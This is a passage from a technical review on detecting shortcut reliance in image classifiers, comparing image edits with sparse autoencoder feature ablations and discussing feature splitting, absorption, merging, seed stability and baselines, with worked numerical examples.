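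Sharma proposes ablating groups of related features next. To choose a group, a researcher could blur the landing gear, list the features whose values fall, and ablate only those in the original photograph. If a handful of them reproduced most of the drop, the SAE would have split one cue among them. If reproducing it took hundreds of features with different labels, the classifier would probably be combining many cues.

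### Where a feature is active and what activates it

Sharma blurred the parts of the image where each feature was most active. Those are the right parts to blur only if their content activates the feature, and in many networks it doesn't. A vision transformer mixes information between patches at every layer, so a patch's activation in a late layer can depend on something on the other side of the image.

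In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak introduce Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE), a method for finding what actually causes a feature to activate. CaFE traces a feature's value at one patch back through the SAE's encoder and the transformer to the input, and scores every input patch by how much it contributed. One example is a CLIP feature that they named "Despair". In one image it was most active on a patch of floor in the background, but CaFE attributed this activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. The feature was active only when spilled pills appeared together with a frowning face, so blurring the floor would not show what activates it.

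The scores are estimates, so Han, Kim and Kwak checked them with insertion tests, which are a kind of image edit:

1. Start with a blank image.
2. Add patches from the original photograph one after another, beginning with the highest-ranked.
3. After each addition, measure how much of the feature's original value has returned.

They ran the test twice, ranking the patches once by attribution score and once by the feature's own value. Attribution did better across the layers of CLIP ViT-L/14, and slightly better even for features active in the expected place. Of the four attribution methods they compared, the best was AttnLRP, which is designed for transformers.

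To find out how common the problem is, they checked the first 100 features at each layer by hand and counted those whose most active patches didn't match their causes. There were few before layer 9 and about 14% at layer 22. These counts depend on their judgement of what a mismatch is, but 14% is enough to matter for anyone who edits a late layer and labels features from highlighted patches.

A mostly blank picture is an unusual input. The insertion test also measures the feature's value, not the classifier's answer, so the results show how the image affects the feature but don't show that the feature affects any prediction.

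In the aircraft study, this first link held at least partly. Blurring the 3×3 block of patches lowered the feature's value at its top patch by 1.58, compared with 0.29 for blurring a random region. Blurring the top patch alone lowered it by only 0.31, so most of what activated these features was in the neighbouring patches, even in a convolutional network.

*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) edits an SAE feature and reconstructs a picture from the edited activation, so that a person can see what the edit changed. Amplifying one feature consistently made a strip more prominent across several images. The same method could reveal that a "red" feature also changes a digit's shape. However, the picture also depends on the network that reconstructs it, so some of the visible change may be details that network adds because they usually accompany red.

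### Counting label changes

*Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables* (Hinns and Martens, 2024) presents a systematic test for shortcuts based on image edits. The method divides each image into named segments, such as "rock" or "tree", edits the segments one at a time, and records which edits change the predicted label. It then totals the results by segment name in a counterfactual frequency table.

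Hinns and Martens's simplest test used handwritten digits. They gave each of the ten classes its own background colour and trained a small network, which soon reached nearly 100% accuracy on both training and test images. Colour matched the label on every image, so these images could not show whether the network used colour or shape. To make the two conflict, they changed each background to the colour of the next class. The table gives a frequency of 100% for all ten classes. This presumably means that every prediction changed, since they call the shortcut ever-present. Elsewhere in the paper, however, frequency often means a segment's share of all the label changes, which would always be 100% here because each image has only one segment.

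The results on photographs are harder to interpret. One network learned to recognise actions from pictures in which all the climbers were on rock walls. It scored 99.43% on the training images and 21.41% on test images with other settings. Blurring rock accounted for 46.2% of the label changes in the climbing class, compared with 11.7% for blurring trees. This is consistent with the network using rock as a shortcut, but rock also appears in most of these pictures and often fills much of the frame, so it would rank high even if blurring any pixel had the same effect on the label.

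How often an edit changes the label depends on which images are counted. Hinns and Martens added watermarks to 10% of the horse photographs and trained a network to distinguish horses from zebras. Removing a watermark changed the label in only 1.2% of all training images, compared with 5.3% for blurring trees and 4.6% for blurring grass. But most images had no watermark. Where the software detected one, removing it changed the label 24.5% of the time. This was the highest rate for any common segment, though only slightly above banners (23.8%) and rocks (21.7%). These rates also come from different kinds of edits, since a generative model filled in the watermarks while the other segments were only blurred.

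Hinns and Martens argue that the edit should depend on the segment, because blurring may change still water very little but fur a great deal. In photographs of boats, they used a generative model to replace the water with grass. This changed the label given by ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, for 68.8% of the river segments and 71.5% of the sea segments. In one image, though, the generative model also altered the faces of the people on the boat and added text over the grass. Replacing the water with other water would show how many labels change because of such damage.

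An image test can also measure how strongly a classifier depends on a shortcut. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) uses images in which the intended object and the shortcut can be set independently. For colour and background shortcuts, a ResNet-18 relied mostly on the object when the shortcut was weakly correlated with the label in training, on both about equally at intermediate correlations, and mostly on the shortcut at high correlations. Editing features in the same networks would be a useful check on whether feature edits measure reliance, because their effect should grow with the correlation.

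### An agent that runs its own image tests

These tests need a person to choose the segments or the edit. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, gave that job to a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent proposes a property that a classifier might rely on, generates or edits images to test the idea, looks at the scores and revises its proposal. It then checks its conclusion on new images, some with the property and some without. If the scores don't separate the two sets well enough, it starts another round. Most runs took two to four rounds.

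To test the agent against known answers, the researchers built 130 object recognisers with planted reliances of 18 types, including colour, material, background and the age or gender of a person in the picture. Each recogniser combines an object detector with a second network that checks for the planted property and lowers the score if it is missing. For example, a bus recogniser that relies on redness gives its full score only to red buses. The agent's descriptions became better at predicting the scores over successive rounds. GPT-4 compared descriptions with the true reliance and, for strongly planted reliances, chose the agent's over those of three simpler methods about 60% of the time, a modest advantage.

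Ten more recognisers had two planted properties each. Five required both, such as a wooden bench on a beach, and the agent identified both properties in four of them. The other five required only one of the two, and the agent found both properties in just one of these, probably because it stopped after finding the first. But recognisers that need only one property are hard for any test that removes one thing at a time. If a bench is both wooden and on a beach, repainting the wood as metal doesn't change the result, because the beach is enough. An image edit that has no effect therefore doesn't prove that the classifier doesn't use the property, just as ablating one of several sufficient features can have no effect.

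In tests of widely used networks, the agent also found that CLIP recognises teachers partly by classroom backgrounds, and that YOLOv8, an object detector used for driving scenes, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. The evidence is a difference in scores between two sets of generated images. A pedestrian on a crosswalk may also be larger or easier to see than one elsewhere, so placing the same pedestrian in scenes with and without a crosswalk would be a stronger test. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the quality of the generated images, and that the agent's expectations can bias what it tests.

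### When a cue spreads beyond its place in the image

Image edits can also show why an internal edit fails. Wang and Lu studied this in *Inference Dynamics* (November 2026) with Waterbirds and UrbanCars, a dataset of cars in which both the background and a second object are shortcuts. The paper's subtitle, "Image Classifiers Keep Using Visual Cues After They Are Removed", refers to removing a cue inside the network. That edit stopped working, but removing the cue from the picture did lower the classifier's score. Wang and Lu kept only the images where it lowered the score of the predicted class by at least 0.5.

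They first made a matched copy of each image without the cue. For Waterbirds, they kept the bird's pixels and swapped a land background for water or the reverse. They ran the classifier on both versions. At a chosen layer of the original run, they then replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the copy, and let the network continue. The result is a ratio:

```
W = (original score − score after replacing activations)
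    / (original score − score on the image without the cue)
```

Suppose removing the background lowers a score from 10 to 4. If replacing the background activations at an early layer also lowers it to 4, then W = 1. If the same replacement at a later layer lowers it only to 9, then W = 1/6, so most of the cue's effect reaches the output through activations that were not replaced.

W fell to 0.2 or below and stayed there for at least three successive measured layers in 86–93% of the pairs, depending on the dataset and network. The median starting point of this stretch was 57–66% of the way through the network. In most cases, the difference between the two runs had already spread beyond the cue's location before W fell, so the activations for the bird contained information about the water.

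This follows partly from the design of one of the two networks, the vision transformer ViT-B/16. It normally makes its prediction from a separate class token, which Wang and Lu never replaced. Replacing the image patches after the last layer therefore can't affect the prediction, so W must end at zero. How early W falls is still a finding, and this explanation doesn't apply to the other network, ResNet-50, which has no class token.

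Their controls are the best of any image-edit study discussed here. The most important is a sham edit, which swaps one land background for another, so that the image changes but the cue doesn't. Neither the sham edit nor replacing random regions of the same size reproduced the pattern. Enlarging the replaced region delayed the loss of control but didn't prevent it. Two ways of choosing the new background gave similar depths for the same image (rank correlation 0.79 over 2,312 pairs). For the swapped backgrounds, an automatic check allowed no change beyond rounding error outside the edited region.

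Feature edits in a late layer should not be limited to the patches where the cue is visible. Ablating a "water" feature in the water patches may do little if the bird patches or the class token already carry the same information. This may partly explain why Sharma's edit of a single patch was weak. It cannot explain the result of editing all 49 patches, because that edit covered everything the aircraft classifier then averaged, so other features must account for the difference.

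### The four possible outcomes

An image edit and a feature edit are comparable only if they target the same concept on the same images and use the same score. Few studies meet these conditions. Sharma's blur removed regions rather than concepts, and Wang and Lu replaced whole activations instead of SAE features. It also helps to record how much the feature's value changes when the image is edited. If repainting a red 7 in another color doesn't change the value of the "red" feature, the feature's label is wrong, regardless of how either edit affects the prediction.

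*Representation Is Not Reliance* found candidate shortcut concepts in a network trained on biased data. A network trained without the bias still represented them as separate, coherent patterns. In such a network, a "red" feature could be correctly labelled even if neither editing the feature nor editing the image changed the prediction.

| Does the image edit matter? | Does the feature edit matter? | Most direct explanation | Explanations still open |
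|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The classifier uses the concept, at least partly through this feature | The image edit changed a second property, which the feature really represents; the feature carries only a small part of the effect; the feature edit produced an unnatural activation |
| Yes | No | The classifier uses the concept through other features | The feature was inactive on these images; the SAE split or missed the concept; the edit covered too few patches; the image edit caused artefacts or removed other cues |
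| No | Yes | The feature represents something else that the classifier uses | The image edit left the concept partly visible; another cue in the image was enough to keep the answer; the feature edit disturbed the network in a way that ordinary images never do |
| No | No | The classifier does not use the concept on these images | Another cue was enough to keep the answer; both edits were too weak; the researcher counted only changed labels and missed a change in the score |

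## Whether one feature corresponds to one concept

If recolouring a digit changes the classifier's answer but ablating the "red" feature does not, the SAE may have no single feature for red. An SAE is trained to rebuild activations from few active features, and having one feature per concept is only one way to do that. Researchers have found several other arrangements, mostly in language models, where a concept such as a word's first letter is easy to check. Depending on the arrangement, a classifier can seem to rely on a shortcut less or more than it does.

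### Splitting

An SAE can divide one concept among several features. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, looked for features in Gemma-2-2B that respond to the first letter of a word. One SAE had two features for the letter L, one for words that start with "l" and one for words that start with "L". Ablating only the lower-case feature would leave the information about words that start with "L" intact.

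Suppose an SAE divides red into two features, "red, thick strokes" and "red, thin strokes". Each is active on half of the red digits and adds 6 points to the score there. Ablating the thick-stroke feature lowers the average score of red 7s by 3 points, which understates the contribution of colour by half. On the thick red 7s alone, the score drops by 6 points. A researcher can recognise this split by counting how many red images activate the feature. Counting doesn't work if several red features are active on the same image, because each ablation then removes only part of the colour from every image.

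The pieces of a split concept can also look unrelated. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) use the term "feature sharding" for features that have nearly the same decoder direction but become active in different contexts. For example, an SAE might represent colour with a separate feature for each kind of context in which colour matters. Zhang and Wang measured two such features in the language model Pythia-160M, one active on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder directions had a cosine of 0.74, yet only 7 of the 366 words that activated either feature activated both. When Zhang and Wang added each direction to activations where neither feature was naturally active, both edits raised the score of the same target word, by 0.56 and 0.61 on average, and their overall effects were nearly parallel.

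Someone who labelled these two features from their top examples would have no reason to ablate them together, so it helps to search the SAE for other features with decoder directions close to the "red" feature's. Near-duplicates are most common among the features that matter most for a frequent shortcut. Zhang and Wang ranked the features in each of more than 600 language-model SAEs by their average share of the total activation. In the median SAE, features in the top quarter had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active feature.

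A researcher can also find the pieces with a sparse probe, which predicts a concept from only k features. If the prediction improves sharply when k goes from one to two, as it did for the letter L, the second feature probably represents part of the concept. For coloured digits, the probe needs a balanced sample, because on biased images a feature for low digits would also help to predict red, and the researcher would mistake it for a piece of the colour.

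### Absorption

A general feature can also be inactive on some examples of its concept while a more specific feature activates instead, which Chanin and colleagues call absorption. In Gemma-2-2B, they found a feature that seemed to represent "starts with S". It was active on most such words but not on "short", although the model could identify the first letter of "short". A second feature, active on variants of "short", provided that information instead. Its decoder direction was about a fifth as similar to the S direction found by a probe as the first feature's was, but its value was about five times as high, so it added roughly the same amount of the S direction to the model's activation.

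Ablating the "short" feature lowered the model's score for S far more than ablating any other feature. Losing information about which word the model was processing could have caused this drop. To test this, Chanin and colleagues removed the S component from the feature's decoder direction and repeated the ablation. It then had no significant effect, so the S component was responsible for the original drop.

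Training favours absorption because it makes the features sparser without making the reconstruction worse. For example, every occurrence of "short" is also a word that starts with S. Suppose the two concepts have perpendicular directions of length 1 and each has the value 1. Two separate features reconstruct the activation exactly, with values that sum to 2. A single feature pointing along the sum of the two directions also reconstructs it exactly, but with a value of √2 ≈ 1.41, so the sparsity penalty is lower. It also takes up only one place in a TopK SAE instead of two.

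Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model with four concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When they changed the data so that the second concept occurred only with the first, the first concept's feature stopped responding whenever the second concept was present. They also found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested.

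In a shortcut test, absorption usually makes the classifier's reliance on the shortcut look smaller than it is. An SAE might have a general "bandage" feature that does not activate on green bandages because a "green bandage" feature has absorbed it. Ablating the "bandage" feature would then not change the classifier's mistakes on lesions with green bandages.

Biased data can make the digit the more specific concept. If every 3 in the SAE's training images is red, "3" implies "red" just as "short" implies "starts with S". The SAE can then switch off its red feature on 3s and include redness in the feature for 3. In the small digit classifier, the red 3 gets 6 points from colour and 4 from shape. Ablating "red" would remove none of these points and ablating "3" would remove all 10, so a researcher would wrongly conclude that the classifier recognises 3s entirely by shape. Testing on red 7s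 could reveal the mistake if the SAE's training data included both red and green 7s, because "7" would not imply "red" and the red feature would still activate on red 7s.

### Merging

A feature that carries both colour and shape can make a classifier seem to use colour when it doesn't. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found that SAEs merge concepts when the concepts are correlated and the SAE has fewer features than there are concepts in the activations. They consider both conditions almost certain to hold in language models. The reconstruction term of the loss causes the merging, which gets worse as the SAE gets narrower. In a biased classifier, the shortcut and the label are correlated by definition.

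In a small numerical example, each activation has two numbers, colour (1 for red, 0 for green) and shape (1 for a low digit, 0 for a high one). Half the digits are low, and 90% of the low digits and 10% of the high ones are red. The SAE has only one feature for both concepts. A feature that points purely along colour leaves an average squared error of 0.25, even with the best offset. A feature that points halfway between colour and shape leaves only 0.05, because it reconstructs red low digits and green high digits exactly and errs only on the other 10% of images. Minimising reconstruction error therefore favours the mixed feature.

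The images that activate this feature most are all red low digits, so a person could easily label it "red". Suppose the classifier ignores colour and computes the score 4 × shape − 2, where a positive score means "low".

| Image | Colour, shape | Feature value | Score | Score after ablating "red" | Score after recolouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red 3 | 1, 1 | 1.41 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Green 3 | 0, 1 | 0.71 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
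| Red 7 | 1, 0 | 0.71 | −2 | −4 | −2 |
| Green 7 | 0, 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Ablating "red" changes the label of the red 3 to "high", although the classifier doesn't use colour. Testing on conflicting inputs doesn't reveal the error, because the score of the red 7 also falls. Checking that the feature responds to colour doesn't reveal it either, because painting the red 3 green halves the feature's value. The researcher can find the error only by looking at how the classifier responds to the recoloured image, or by noticing that replacing the 3 with a 7 also halves the feature's value.

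Ablating the same feature can also make a classifier seem to rely on colour less than it does. In a classifier that uses only colour and computes 4 × colour − 2, redness adds 4 points to the score of the red 7. Ablating the mixed feature removes only 2 of those points, because the rest of the colour is in the reconstruction error, which the researcher adds back.

### Training the SAE on balanced data

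Rebalancing the classifier's training data would change the classifier, but a researcher can train the SAE on other images. If all four combinations of colour and shape are equally common in those images, the pure colour feature and the mixed feature both leave an error of 0.25. The sparsity penalty then favours the pure feature because its average value is 0.50, compared with 0.71 for the mixed one. Balancing the data removes one of the two conditions in *Feature Hedging*, so it should reduce merging. It should also stop "3" from implying "red", which would remove that cause of absorption.

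The remedy needs many conflicting inputs, which are often scarce, and it corrects only the correlations that someone thought to balance. When nobody has identified the shortcut, training the SAE on a broad collection of images is a partial substitute. Stevens and colleagues, for instance, trained their SAE on general ImageNet photographs instead of the bird photographs they later tested.

Training an SAE on balanced images also can't separate concepts that the classifier has combined. If a late layer adds the evidence from colour and shape into a single "low digit" value, no SAE trained on that layer can recover how much each contributed. To measure how much balancing helps, a researcher could train two SAEs on the same biased classifier, one on biased images and one on balanced images, and compare how their "red" features respond when the digits change colour or shape.

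### SAEs of different sizes

A larger SAE doesn't have to merge as many concepts, because it has more features. But Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that larger SAEs don't simply give a more complete list of the same concepts. They trained eight SAEs, with between 768 and 98,304 features, on one layer of the language model GPT-2 small, and copied features from larger SAEs into smaller ones.

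Some copied features improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, so they carried information it had missed. Others made the reconstruction worse because the smaller SAE already represented their information, and the reconstruction now included it twice. Some of these resembled several of the smaller SAE's features, which suggested that the larger SAE had combined them.

Leask and colleagues examined such combinations by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of an existing one. The second SAE split many of these directions into interpretable parts. For example, it split the direction of an "Einstein" feature into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". A specific and easily labelled feature is therefore not necessarily a basic unit.

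An example with three colours and three shapes shows why one feature may not correspond to one concept. A small SAE might have six features, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger SAE might have nine, one for each combination, and use only one. The sparsity penalty favours the second solution even when colour and shape are independent, so balanced data do not guarantee a separate feature for colour.

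A digit SAE of this kind would have features for "red 3" and "red 7" but none for "red". Ablating "red 3" would remove the shape along with the colour, so the test would overstate the effect of colour on 3s. The ablation would not change predictions on red 7s, even if the classifier misreads all of them because of their colour.

Leask and colleagues recommend trying SAEs of several sizes and choosing the one that best suits the task. For a shortcut test, a good size is one where some feature changes a lot when the digit's colour changes and very little when its shape changes. Reconstruction quality can't replace this check because it generally improves with size, whether or not colour has its own feature.

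### SAEs from different seeds

SAEs of the same size, trained on the same data, can also divide the activations differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (November 2026) provides part of the evidence. It tested matched ablations on five SAEs in each of three settings, using 128 features from each SAE. The table gives the share of matched pairs whose ablations had similar effects, and the share of features that passed the test with all four other SAEs.

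| Network and layer | Features in the SAE | Average number active per patch | Pairs that passed | Features that passed with all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 70% | 58% |

The matches were far better than chance. When the second SAE had random decoder directions, none of 3,200 pairs passed in any setting. No pairs passed when the matches were shuffled among trained features, either. The SAEs with the fewest active features reproduced best, but the settings also differed in network, layer and size, so the cause is unclear.

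A close match in decoder direction was not enough, because two features can point the same way and be active on different patches. The difference between what two features add to the activations, relative to the size of the first feature's contribution, is

```
error = 1 + r² − 2 r c ρ
```

where c is the cosine between the decoder directions, ρ is the cosine between the two features' values across patches, and r is the ratio of their overall sizes. Suppose two features have almost the same direction (c = 0.98) and the same size (r = 1), but their values agree only moderately (ρ = 0.7). The error is 2 − 1.37 = 0.63, well above the limit of 0.25 that the study used. This calculation doesn't require running the rest of the network, yet it correctly predicted the outcome of the full comparison for about 99% of the pairs.

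Splitting explains few of the failures. If the second SAE had split a feature into several, ablating them together should have reproduced the original effect. But replacing the single match with up to eight features raised the number of passes in the best setting only from 1,790 to 1,795 out of 2,560. Using a weighted sum of all the second SAE's features raised it to 1,852.

If a researcher finds a "red" feature but can't reproduce its effect with another SAE, the first result is still worth keeping, since the first edit did change the classifier's output. The failure shows that the size of the effect depends on how the SAE divides the activation. The test was strict because it compared changes in the network's whole output, so two edits that fail it could still flip the same labels. It also can't show whether colour features are more or less stable than others, because more than nine in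 ten of the sampled features had no reliable name.

### Effects that the label does not predict

Even a feature with a good label may not have one fixed effect. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) ablated the same feature in up to 64 contexts and recorded how the score of every word in Gemma-2-2B's vocabulary changed. If the feature had a fixed effect, these changes would point in the same direction in every context.

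Among features selected because they help the model name the country a city is in, that was true of only 5 out of 7,715 in a standard SAE, 14 out of 1,167 in a TopK SAE and 6 out of 1,750 in a Matryoshka SAE. Between 14% and 36% had effects with a simpler structure spread over a few directions, and most of the rest fitted no clear pattern. Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing a "France" feature might favour other countries in one sentence and other languages in another.

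A feature can have a strong effect even if the direction of that effect is inconsistent. In one task, the model had to match pairs of words to arbitrary labels given in the prompt. Ablating nine TopK features that were active throughout the task lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Ablating nine other features, matched for how often and how strongly they were active, left it at 93.6% on average. The correct label differed from prompt to prompt, so features that help find it should affect different words each time.

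These results are less worrying for a classifier with two classes than for a language model. Two effects on a language model's output can differ across many thousands of tokens, while two effects on a single score can differ only in size and sign. Effects that switched between two opposite directions were also rare, with 14 cases across the three SAEs. A shortcut test should still report the effect on each image as well as the average. If ablating "red" raised some scores and lowered others, the average could be close to zero even in a classifier that depends heavily on colour.

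The same kind of feature can also differ in importance between families of SAEs. When Cho and colleagues ablated single-word features, the feature's word roughly kept its rank for 96–98% of features in the LlamaScope SAEs (on Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B), compared with 62–71% in the GemmaScope SAEs (on two Gemma-2 models). They attribute the gap mainly to how the SAEs were trained, but the language models also differed and could be responsible.

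Comparisons within one model are safer. On Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-3-1B, BatchTopK features had larger effects than GemmaScope features for the same words. When Cho and colleagues changed only the SAE's activation function, the difference reversed, so the activation function can't explain the original difference.

The effects of ablation also depended on the layer. In Gemma-2-2B, late-layer ablations lowered the word's final score 13 to 30 times as much as early-layer ones, while early-layer ablations disrupted the layers after them more. A small change in the output after an early-layer edit is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't need the information.

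A label can also be too broad for what the feature does. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes ablating a single French feature in the language model Gemma 3. The model stopped producing French but could still understand it, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, did not change. "French" is a reasonable label for the inputs that activate the feature, but "a tendency to write French" better describes the feature's effect. The paper concludes that such edits change a model's output but not its knowledge.

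The experiment shows that comprehension does not need this feature. It doesn't show that comprehension and production use entirely separate features, because other French features may serve both. The main lesson for a shortcut test is that an edit can stop a network from acting on information without removing that information. If ablating "red" makes a classifier's labels independent of colour, a probe may still detect the colour from other features, and a newly trained final layer could learn to use it again.

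### Random and supervised baselines

A striking result from an SAE feature may be due more to searching through many features than to what the SAE learned. Someone who looks through 50,000 features for the one that best predicts redness will find a good candidate even if few of the features represent anything meaningful. Korznikov and colleagues tested how much the learned features matter by leaving either the encoder or the decoder at its random starting values and training the rest. When they predicted concepts from the best five features, these partly random SAEs scored only 3–8% lower than fully trained ones. A version whose decoder directions could move only slightly from their random starting values came close to fully trained SAEs at preserving a language model's predictions, and sometimes did better.

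Despite these results, trained features differ from random ones. In the comparison across seeds, ablating a trained feature often had the same effect as ablating its match in another trained SAE, but never the same effect as ablating its match in an SAE with random directions. On DINOv2's layer 6, the random-direction SAEs also needed about twice as many active features and left 18.5% of the variance unexplained, compared with 10.5% for the trained SAEs. Training therefore finds structure that recurs across seeds, although good predictions from a handful of features are weak evidence of such structure.

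The usual control in a shortcut test compares the "red" feature with a random feature, which no search selected. A tougher control is to repeat the whole search in a partly random SAE, whose decoder directions are random, and ablate the best "red" feature found there. If this corrects as many red 7s as ablating the original feature, the original result is little evidence of what the trained SAE has learned.

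Labels offer a yardstick at the other end. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, computed a direction for each known property directly from labelled examples. For colour, their formula would be

```
u_red = (mean activation on red images) − (mean activation on all images)
```

One experiment used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". The properties studied were the two names and the order in which they first appear. Directions computed from labels for these properties reconstructed the relevant activations well enough for the model to do the task, and adding and subtracting these directions changed one property at a time.

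Some SAEs trained without labels on sentences from the same task edited these properties about as effectively. This is good evidence that SAE features can give precise control. Makelov and colleagues also saw SAEs split what seemed to be one concept into many features. Chanin and colleagues got less favourable results in their experiments on first letters, where no single SAE feature identified the letter as well as a supervised probe did.

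In a shortcut test, a supervised colour direction can help interpret a null result from an SAE feature. If removing the direction lowers the score of red 7s by 6 points and ablating the SAE's "red" feature lowers it by 1, the classifier uses colour, but the feature captures little of the colour information it uses. If neither edit has an effect, it is less likely that the classifier relies on colour at that layer.

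However, the supervised direction needs balanced images. With the two-number activations above, a balanced sample gives u_red = (1, 0.5) − (0.5, 0.5) = (0.5, 0), which is pure colour. The biased sample gives (1, 0.9) − (0.5, 0.5) = (0.5, 0.4), which contains almost as much shape as colour. The correlation between colour and shape also complicates the advice to train an SAE on the task's own data, because an SAE trained on a biased classifier's data is more likely to merge the two into one feature.

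Labels of image features also need a baseline. In September 2026, Chiaburu and colleagues measured how well a label predicts a feature's behaviour. They described image patches in words and had a language model infer a label from five images that strongly activated the feature. The model then used the label to predict the feature's values on other images. A correlation of 1 between predicted and true values would mean the label was perfect, and a correlation of 0 would mean it was useless.

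The experiments covered 27 combinations of SAE design, vision network and image collection. The SAEs reconstructed between 89% and 99% of the variance, but their average label scores were low, from 0.02 to 0.43. In one setting, shuffling the descriptions lowered the score from 0.35 to −0.01, so the measure captures something about the features. Low scores are harder to interpret, because the written descriptions may have left out the detail that activated a feature. In a small survey, the language model's scores correlated moderately with people's scores (0.62 over 14 images), but the plausible range was wide, from 0.13 to 0.87.

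Even excellent reconstruction is not evidence that the label "red" is correct. A simple way to test the label is to predict the feature's value on new digits from their colour alone, including digits where colour and shape conflict. This tests only what activates the feature, so the researcher still has to ablate it to see how it affects the classifier.

### A useful handle that is not a basic unit

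An ablation can be informative even if the feature is neither unique nor basic. The edit subtracts a known vector from an activation, and the response of the later layers shows how the classifier behaves. Suppose a feature's value falls when a red 7 turns green but barely changes when the digit's shape changes. Suppose also that ablating the feature corrects the classifier's predictions for red 7s, and that ablating matched controls doesn't. This is good evidence that the classifier uses colour information along that direction, even if another SAE would divide redness differently.

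Leask and colleagues accept this use of SAEs, although they doubt that SAEs find a unique and complete set of units. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) turns this use into a procedure for a network trained on particle-physics data. It selects features by their association with a concept on one set of events and checks the association on another. It then calls a feature causal for an output only if its effect is large enough, exceeds that of matched controls and is specific to the concept. Sparse probes show how many features it takes to predict the concept, and a probe on the full activation serves as the supervised reference. None of these steps requires the SAE to have found the network's true units.

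This defence is much weaker when an ablation has no effect, because splitting or absorption may have left the colour in other features. It also doesn't justify treating the size of an effect as a measure of how much the classifier relies on colour. One SAE's "red" feature might contribute 6 points to the score of a red 7 and another's only 3, and both measurements could be correct. Repainting the digit gives the total effect of colour on the score without depending on either SAE.
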